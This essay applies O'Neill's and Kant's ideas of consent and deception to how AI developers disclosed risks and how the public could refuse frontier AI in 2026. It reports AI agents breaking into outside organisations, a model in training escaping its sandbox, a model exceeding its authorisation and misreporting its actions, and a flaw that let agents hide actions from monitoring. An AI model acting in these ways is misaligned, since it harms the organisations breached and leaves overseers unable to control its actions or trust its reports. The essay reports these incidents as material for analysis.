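Incidents test candour better than grades do, because their dates can be compared. The longest delay in 2026 concerned the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced these filters in May 2025, but that they did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors tried out its models. A Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), adds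 that about 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the record-keeping, so nothing appeared in the company's monitoring. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 of them, but the company found no clear malicious use.

The other two cases involve AI agents breaking into real organisations. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates for this incident come from OpenAI's August technical report, except the last, which comes from a *Guardian* story linked on a campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. Mowshowitz says Anthropic discovered the breaches only in a large retrospective review prompted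 by events at OpenAI.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Wait after the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon filters off for Anthropic's contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Three and a half to four and a half months |
| Contractors obtain access to Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, without the filters | About two weeks, in spring 2026 | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Three and a half to four and a half months |
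| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | During tests going back to April 2026 | July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Probably under two weeks |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's part in it: by 22 July | Two days at most |

Once the developers knew that their agents had broken into someone else's computers, they told the public fairly quickly. OpenAI had little choice, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches even though it could perhaps have kept them quiet for longer.

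Much of the public's ignorance came from the developers' own ignorance. For eleven months Anthropic did not know that its filters were off, and in February, during that period, it published a risk report that did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Even someone who read the whole report would have come away with a false picture. O'Neill would count this as an honest mistake, not as deception. A promise to disclose would not have helped, because Anthropic did not yet know about the problem. According to the Russian article, Anthropic said that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

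By April, however, Anthropic knew about the filters, and it waited until August to disclose them while publishing other documents about its models. It may have had good reasons to wait, such as finishing its search of 133 million conversations, or it may simply have been waiting for its next scheduled report.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review that report's honesty. In the Russian article's paraphrase, the review's findings were that the report was mostly candid, that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed, and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The public therefore knows that something important is missing, but not what it is. Anthropic kept the incident secret but was honest about the omission, so readers can at least ask about it.

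The report is 186 pages long, and most readers would not have got that far. The Next Web considered the lapse in the filters the most serious thing in it, but most of the press led with the change from "very low" to "low". O'Neill's warning about floods of unsorted information seems fair here, although a few journalists and a newsletter writer did sort through the report.

In mid-September, OpenAI made a batch of smaller disclosures covering six incidents from the previous six months, Scripps News reported. Models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation and uploaded files to the public internet, among other things. Some of these incidents may have gone unreported for half a year. OpenAI called its new system for reporting incidents voluntary, since the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

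### Two scorecards

Two projects grade developers on how much they disclose. In the older one, researchers at Stanford and other universities have since 2023 scored companies on 100 indicators of transparency, most of which concern matters other than risk, such as training data, computing power, the model itself and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a mean score of 41 for thirteen companies, 17 points lower than the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

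Part of the fall in scores may come from stricter marking, since the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. The fall in cooperation is harder to explain this way. In 2024, 74% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers compiled its report themselves. The index is also becoming dated. The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026. But Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3 among the models behind the scores, and newer models have replaced all three.

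IBM's score of 95 is of little use to someone who fears a catastrophe, since IBM is not among the companies building the most capable models. The second scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), is more relevant. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts read the evidence, including the companies' answers to a survey, and gave each company a letter grade in each area. The institute then averaged the grades. In the overall scores below, a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

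| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade, and for the three leaders it was the highest grade they received. These experts therefore judge the leading developers to be better at telling people about their work than at making it safe. The other six tell people rather little, and someone exposed to a risk from DeepSeek or Mistral would have much less information than someone exposed to the same risk from Anthropic.

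The grades are averages of the experts' opinions, and the evidence predates the July incidents. A grade such as B+ also leaves out the experts' specific complaints. They thought that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies behave, and they wanted Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the experts, welcomed chief executives' recent talk of a slowdown but said they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

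### Who gets to read the reports

Companies have volunteered much of this information. In the foreword to its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) accepts that it owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. Anyone who thinks silence is wrong only if the developer had a prior duty to disclose might read this as admitting that duty. But a company can change what it volunteers, so legal requirements matter too.

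California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary does not have to include a probability. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but they must generally say what kind of material they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that believed the probability of catastrophe was 5% would presumably break this rule by publishing 0.1%, but might not break it by publishing "low".

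Some of the most important information goes only to officials. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal model use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. The state's public records law exempts these reports from disclosure. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that aggregates and anonymizes the incidents. A Californian official might therefore learn about a model like Model 2 well before the people it could endanger, who might never learn what the official had read.

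The Act also defines critical incidents narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. It includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An intrusion into another company's computers that hurts nobody may not qualify.

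New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. If such a rule had covered the lapse in Anthropic's filters, officials would have known about it by early May, though the public might still have waited until August.

Developers of general-purpose AI can choose to sign a European Union code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Exame notes that signatories tend to score slightly higher on the Stanford index, although more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

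Reports to officials can help the public only if the officials pass on what they learn. If a developer told the AI Office that it put the risk at 5%, and the Office told nobody, Europeans would be no better able to consent or refuse than if the developer had kept the figure secret.

Employees might disclose what a developer withholds. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or has violated the Act. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to investigate, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in that it can also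 protect someone who goes public, for instance when officials have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

Companies' whistleblowing policies vary, and even a well-written one may have little effect in practice. The Future of Life Institute's experts rated Meta's policy reasonable, but thought that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise policies of their own.

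Some employees resign so that they can speak. Scripps News credits an Anthropic researcher who left in September with amplifying the debate about AI's dangers. An engineer in California who had seen her directors' 5% estimate and wanted to keep her job could take it to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not protect her if she took it to the newspapers.

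## What means of refusal people have, and whether refusal has changed anything

An engineer who took her directors' 5% estimate to the newspapers would tell people what they were facing but would not give them a way to stop it. O'Neill counts dissent as genuine only if it can avert or modify what someone proposes. Objections to advanced AI are now common, but they have much more rarely changed what a developer could do, and the clearest cases concern buildings.

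### What people tell pollsters

In August 2023, 72% of the American voters YouGov surveyed wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-4, and the company has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In February, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who thought it too quick barely changed, although between the two surveys AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers and the heads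 of AI companies had called for a slowdown. The surveys are not quite comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

People who think AI development is moving too fast may not want it to stop, so some pollsters have asked about pauses and bans. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports Americans' answers to a question about a pause that some experts had proposed. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays a poll that Public First ran in six countries for Politico. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies.

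| Source | People asked | Question or choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| Irtafax | Over 2,000 people each in the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain, 13–15 September 2026 | AI is already advanced enough and needs a pause, or work on more powerful models should continue | Pause 45–51%, continue 31–40%, depending on the country |
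| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, report of June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

People's answers depend heavily on which alternative a survey offers. In the last survey, respondents preferred a ban to no rules by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 45. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, which may have affected its wording, but other pollsters have found a similar reluctance to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted on 16–18 September. People wanted AI slowed down, but very few wanted it stopped, partly because most thought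 the country had to compete with China. Most of these people apparently want to modify the project rather than avert it, and O'Neill's condition covers both.

Opposition seems firmer when people are asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe.

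Many of those who object have some idea of the stakes. In the six-country poll, an average of 12% agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and between 55% and 65% in each country thought the risk was at least moderate. These are lay opinions, and some people may have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought. But the figures suggest that the public's objection to rapid AI development goes beyond a dislike of chatbots.

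People can also object without expecting it to make any difference. Most adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey thought that someone would build superhuman AI anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was probably right, even though a national pollster had just asked for his opinion.

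### Signing a letter

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Its more than 100,000 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is close to a demand for the public's consent, but nobody has to meet it because the statement is not binding.

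In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Unlike most of the earlier signatories, they help build AI and could refuse to continue. If enough of them stopped work, the project would stop too. But signing a letter does not itself stop any work, and the engineers' power may shrink as AI systems take over more of their work.

By September, chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also joined calls for a slower pace and stronger safety measures, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Unlike employees or the public, they could have acted on those calls immediately, at least in their own companies.

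### What using ChatGPT shows

OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven, and that presumably most of them use it by choice. O'Neill regards such choices as better evidence of trust than answers to pollsters. In her 2002 lectures, she suspected that Britain's supposed crisis of trust was mostly talk, since people who said they mistrusted hospital consultants still wanted their operations and were cross when these were delayed. By this reasoning, a man who complains to a pollster about AI and then asks ChatGPT to plan his holiday trusts it more than he says.

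The man who plans his holiday with ChatGPT does trust it for that purpose. But O'Neill also says that she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and that people smooth out such distinctions when they answer pollsters. Trusting ChatGPT to recommend a hotel in Lisbon is different from trusting OpenAI to decide whether to build a more dangerous model. The man can't opt out of the risk from that decision, because closing his account would leave him just as exposed.

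O'Neill's warning that conduct reveals little about trust where people cannot opt out therefore applies to both users and non-users. The 1.2 billion users have not accepted a risk of catastrophe by logging in. Nor does staying away show that the other seven billion have rejected it, since some of them lack a reliable internet connection. An October Ipsos poll suggests that Americans readily distinguish the AI products they use from the wider project of developing AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said that AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

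The polls are also weak evidence, since people give up nothing by answering them. Seeing what people choose when their decision takes effect would be more informative, and some Americans had such a decision to make on 3 November 2026.

### The data-centre votes

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which usually need permission from local authorities. During the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes* explains that voters there rejected an amendment that would have required extra review of industrial projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the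 measures began as citizens' initiatives. It also cites an estimate by a campaign group, Data Center Resistance, that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

People's refusal had an effect in Ohio and Kansas. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright, including Granville and Piqua, and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A company that wanted to build in one of these places now has to change its plan or go elsewhere.

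Developers can often build somewhere else. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a planned campus in another part of Ohio, which is 320 times the limit that four of the state's communities set. UA.News says the first phase of construction is due to begin this year. Some of the measures last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review adds that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. The votes could therefore enrich some of the companies that voters wanted to restrain.

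Not many people voted on local moratoriums, either. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes, or fewer than one for every thousand Americans. Of those votes, 77% were for some restriction.

These voters were also objecting to the local effects of data centres rather than to the risk of catastrophe. Jamil Davis, an organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Capital B that people kept bringing up their utility bills and data centres. Elsewhere voters worried about water, noise and land. O'Neill's point that people consent to a proposal under some description of it seems to apply to dissent as well. A woman who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill has not refused a 5% risk of extinction by doing so, just as she would not have accepted one by subscribing to a chatbot. She might vote yes if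 the developer offered to pay for its own power station.

Still, a refusal made for one reason can have other effects. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused all new data-centre connections to the state's power grid pending an energy audit. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him in November, has promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building data centres. Neither measure would shut down the data centres already in Texas, which Slade and colleagues put at more than 400. But International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity. A delay on that scale might slow the training of frontier models, though few people voted with that aim.

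### Electing people who might refuse

Any adult citizen can vote for Congress, which could stop far more than a town council could. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and Democrats won control of both chambers. These results alone don't show that voters were refusing frontier AI.

The evidence for that reading is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calculates that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had been AI "boosters", judging by their votes and public statements. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek also says that the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress hold similar views on AI safety and regulation, and that party predicts a member's position only on data centres. A voter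 who chose a Democrat for fear of human extinction may therefore have elected someone concerned mainly with electricity prices.

Developers and their executives also pay for the campaigns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, which supports stricter rules. A fund linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, and she lost, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). Public First, which part of the AI industry had funded, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost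 in South Carolina*).

Pro-industry donors did better in the primaries. They spent heavily against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress. His defeat would worry any legislator thinking of writing a similar law.

The new Congress has not yet met, so the election has not stopped anything. The International Business Times expects Democrats to begin with investigations, and major legislation to take longer. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. OpenAI is planning a public relations campaign to rename data centres "AI compute campuses", presumably to get rid of the dissent without changing the plans.

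### Laws, courts and boycotts

Congress has passed no law that would let officials block a model because it might cause a catastrophe. In October, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that members of both parties had proposed AI regulations, but that none was likely to advance soon. Trump has refused to slow AI development, arguing that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September, the leading companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews, but the accord is voluntary. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but they cannot replace him until his term ends in January 2029.

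State laws on frontier AI deal mostly with information. California and New York require disclosure, and an Illinois law adds audits. An auditor who finds a developer's safeguards inadequate can embarrass the developer and perhaps prompt someone else to act, but the finding does not require the developer to stop. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

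The European Commission has a stronger power. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it can require them to restrict a model's availability in the European Union, withdraw it or recall it. It does not seem to have used this power yet. The power belongs to officials, whom Europeans influence only through their governments and the European Parliament. It is also limited to the European market. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, people in Madrid would no longer be able to use it, but OpenAI could go on training its successor in the United States, and a catastrophe there would still reach Madrid. The order would affect OpenAI's plans mainly by reducing its revenue. Losing access to a market of about 450 million people could be a serious threat, but a company could also decide to do without it for a while.

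A lawsuit is the closest thing to an individual veto, because a court can order a company to stop and, in principle, one person can bring the case. In American federal courts, however, a plaintiff normally has to show a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent. A 5% chance of a catastrophe from a model that does not exist yet would be hard to present that way, and after the catastrophe there might be nobody left to bring a case. Courts are better at dealing with past harm. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, and it went on building more capable models. Ordinary Californians also cannot sue a developer for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

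Consumers can refuse more easily than anyone else, but perhaps to less effect. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude in protest at the danger of AI has moved her money from one frontier developer to another. ChatGPT still has 1.2 billion weekly users, so consumer refusal has not deprived OpenAI of its market. Investors may have more influence. After the midterms, the share price of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by about 9% in a day. But those investors were reacting to how people had voted, and they feared financial losses rather than the danger of AI itself.

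### Why OpenAI stopped, and started again

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and at the end of that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Critics had been asking for a slowdown for years and might hope that their requests had influenced these decisions.

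OpenAI gave other reasons. Its post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, has a title that recalls the employees' July letter, but it begins with two developments inside the company: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

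The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended other work with its most capable models while it strengthened its defences.

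GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests. It sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. OpenAI decided how to make that trade-off.

Public objection may still have played some part, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out. A company that fears regulation, lawsuits or bad press may set stricter standards, and OpenAI faced all these pressures while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, a plan it has since postponed. But when its test results and the public's wishes conflicted, OpenAI does not seem to have followed the public. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September although it had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity. *The public wants a say in AI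 development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey from that month in which half of the voters said AI was moving too fast.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that the company will sometimes stop, but hardly any evidence that people outside it can make it stop. Similarly, passengers should be glad when their taxi driver stops for a warning light, because they are safer, but they haven't learned whether he would have stopped if they had asked.

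OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October, after fixing the weaknesses that its own agents had found in its defences, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October, so anyone who wanted training to stay paused would have been objecting to a decision that was already three weeks old.

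Outside reviewers had little more power over the restart. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. On 22 October they disclosed that they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

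Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra keeps it out of ChatGPT, but does not require OpenAI to delete the model or stop its own staff from using it. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That activity did not depend on a product release, and the organisations had no opportunity to refuse it.

### Refusing from abroad

People outside the United States object about as often as Americans do. In all six countries in the Public First poll, more people wanted to pause work on more powerful models than to continue it. But a Canadian who wants a pause cannot vote on a data centre in Ohio or for a senator in South Carolina. She can ask her government to keep a product out of Canada or to put pressure on the US government, but neither is likely to change what AI companies in San Francisco do.

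Germans and Spaniards are slightly better placed, because the Commission acts for the whole European Union. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said she favours a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and has announced talks with the leading companies. Nigerians and Bangladeshis have no comparable institution, and their countries' markets are too small to worry a developer. Living in the same country as a developer does not guarantee people power over it either, since people in China cannot vote out the government that regulates DeepSeek and Alibaba.

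How much say foreigners get therefore depends partly on how much American voters want to give them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts on who should manage the risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs, while about 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts chose technology companies. But when Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently, six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. In the Public First poll, almost half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking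 risks.

Some of those risks would fall on people who have no vote in the matter. For example, one of OpenAI's experimental models has already gained access to an Australian health system's database. The patients in that database could complain to their own government, but it does not regulate OpenAI's training runs. They could also write to a member of the United States Congress, but that member would not depend on their votes.

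## Whether frontier development depends on secrecy or on overriding refusal

The Australian patients had no say over OpenAI's training runs because they live in Australia, and presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to exclude them. O'Neill applies her test only to fundamental maxims, so it matters whether a developer relies on people being ignorant or powerless, or they merely happen to be.

### A surprise and a burglary

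A woman asks her friend to come round and help her move a piano that doesn't exist. In one version, guests are hiding in the living room. In another, the woman's brother is emptying the friend's flat while she is out. Both plans depend on the friend believing the same lie, but O'Neill would call the first a friendly surprise and the second a fraud, because the lie serves a different maxim in each.

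Kant seems to have had a similar thought. Kahn quotes a passage from Kant's lectures on ethics in which an untruth is bad if it is "in keeping with our main intent", while joking lies are not immoral if nobody takes them to be true. The surprise party doesn't quite fit the description of a joking lie, since the friend believes in the piano until she opens the door, but her host's main intent is not to mislead her.

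If the friend learned the truth at seven, the host would be disappointed but could still hold the party, because she wanted to give her friend a pleasant evening, while the brother would have to call off the burglary. If the friend had mentioned years ago that she hates surprises, a decent host would have booked a restaurant instead. The brother would have planned the burglary even if he knew she objected.

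A developer's secrecy could be of either kind, and its public statements may not show which. In the 1985 article, O'Neill says deception usually works by revealing lesser intentions, which misleadingly suggest an underlying maxim that people could accept. A developer could do this using only true statements. Long, accurate reports of its safety tests would suggest that it builds only what passes them, even if its directors had already decided to build the next system whatever the tests found.

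### Finding a company's maxim

Some philosophers doubt that a company can have a maxim at all, since only its members have beliefs and intentions. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, sketches an answer from the work of Wayne Sumner and Philip Pettit. Sumner observes that every institution must have a procedure for making collective decisions and acting on them. Pettit argues that a group can decide consistently only if its rules sometimes let it depart from what most of its members think.

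Suppose a company's rule is to build a system if its safeguards are good enough and a rival would otherwise build it first. Of its three directors, Ana believes both conditions are met, Ben believes only the first is, and Carol believes only the second is. If they vote on whether to build, they decide against it by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the company builds. It then acts on a combination of beliefs that only Ana holds. Someone who interviewed all three directors would also have to know the voting procedure to learn what the company was acting on.

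O'Neill extends her test to agencies with procedures like this. She cares about the intention an agent acts on, not the one it states, so a company's mission statement is weak evidence. Better evidence would be what has made the company change course before, and what it pays lobbyists and lawyers to prevent. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that its maxim has an exception for failed safety tests, but they don't suggest one for public refusal.

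The predictable results of a policy are evidence too. If a company keeps its risk estimate secret and this stops legislators from acting, the directors might say they never thought about legislators. That could be true at first, but it becomes much harder to believe if an employee points out the effect and the company still keeps the estimate secret ten months later.

O'Neill does not extend the test to patterns of action that reflect nobody's policy. The eleven months in which Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors may be one such pattern, because nobody had decided to leave them off.

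### A race has no maxim

A race between companies may also be nobody's policy. If five developers each speed up for fear of the other four, all five may end up running a risk that none would have chosen. Because no board voted for the race, the race has no maxim to test.

Each developer nonetheless has a policy, or maxim, for taking part. One developer's might be "keep up with our rivals, whatever the public says", and another's "keep up with our rivals until a rule binds all of us". Only the second leaves room for refusal, although both developers would behave the same way until such a rule existed.

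In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant describes people who think like the second company. Everyone, he says, believes that he would respect other people's rights if he could be sure that everyone else would do the same. Government provides part of that assurance, which Kant calls a great step toward morality, "although not yet a moral step". One could test an executive who says that the race leaves him no choice by offering him that assurance through a law that binds every developer. The race was probably his reason for hurrying if he welcomes the law, but probably not if he spends money to defeat it, unless he has an honest objection, such as that it leaves out his foreign rivals.

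Kant distrusts politicians who justify undermining other states by claiming that those states have evil aims or are likely to become dominant. A developer that justifies its 5% risk by what a more reckless company might do invites the same distrust. Kant also considers a weak state that plans to attack a growing neighbour before the neighbour attacks it. He says that if the weak state announced its plan, the neighbour would strike first. A developer that announced it was rushing to beat a dangerous rival might likewise make the rival rush.

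### If everyone knew and could say no

A rough check on any developer is to ask whether its project would still go ahead if everyone affected knew the facts and could stop it. It is best to imagine these two conditions one at a time. First, people learn that the directors put the risk at 5% and intend to accept it, but they get no new powers. If the project would then collapse, because legislators would ban it or engineers would leave, it depends on ignorance. If it would continue, the next step is to suppose that people also have a binding way to refuse together, such as a vote. If they would use it to stop the project, the project depends on their not having that power.

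But a project can depend on people's ignorance without the developer relying on it. A baker may use an ingredient without realizing that his customers would be horrified to learn of it. A developer can also rely on ignorance that its project doesn't need. A nephew who borrows money from his aunt with a false promise to repay it sets out to deceive her, even if, unknown to him, she would gladly have given him the money. Similarly, a developer might hide its estimate to prevent an outcry that would never have come.

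The check requires more than predicting what people would say, because O'Neill asks whether they could consent or refuse. Even if most people would have said yes, a developer that would have ignored a no is not excused. So the check also depends on how the developer would respond to the answer. If it would try to keep people from learning the facts or gaining the power to act on them, rather than accept a no, then concealment or overriding refusal is part of its maxim.

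Directors are badly placed to run this check on themselves, because people who want to build something readily believe that others would approve. The philosopher Sissela Bok describes the same problem with lies in her 1978 book *Lying*. In Fullinwider's paraphrase, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it is for a good cause, but its victims hardly ever agree. One of Bok's examples is a recruiter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of the method and never considers that someone might use it on her.

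Bok's remedy is for a person tempted to lie to consult her own conscience first, asking among other things whether there is an honest alternative. She should then, if she can, consult other people, including people quite unlike her. For Bok, a justified lie is one that a reasonable public would accept. A developer could similarly show an unpublished estimate in confidence to a few hundred people chosen at random and ask them whether it should stay secret. They could not consent for everyone else, but the directors would learn more from asking them than from imagining what people would say.

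### Kant's publicity principle

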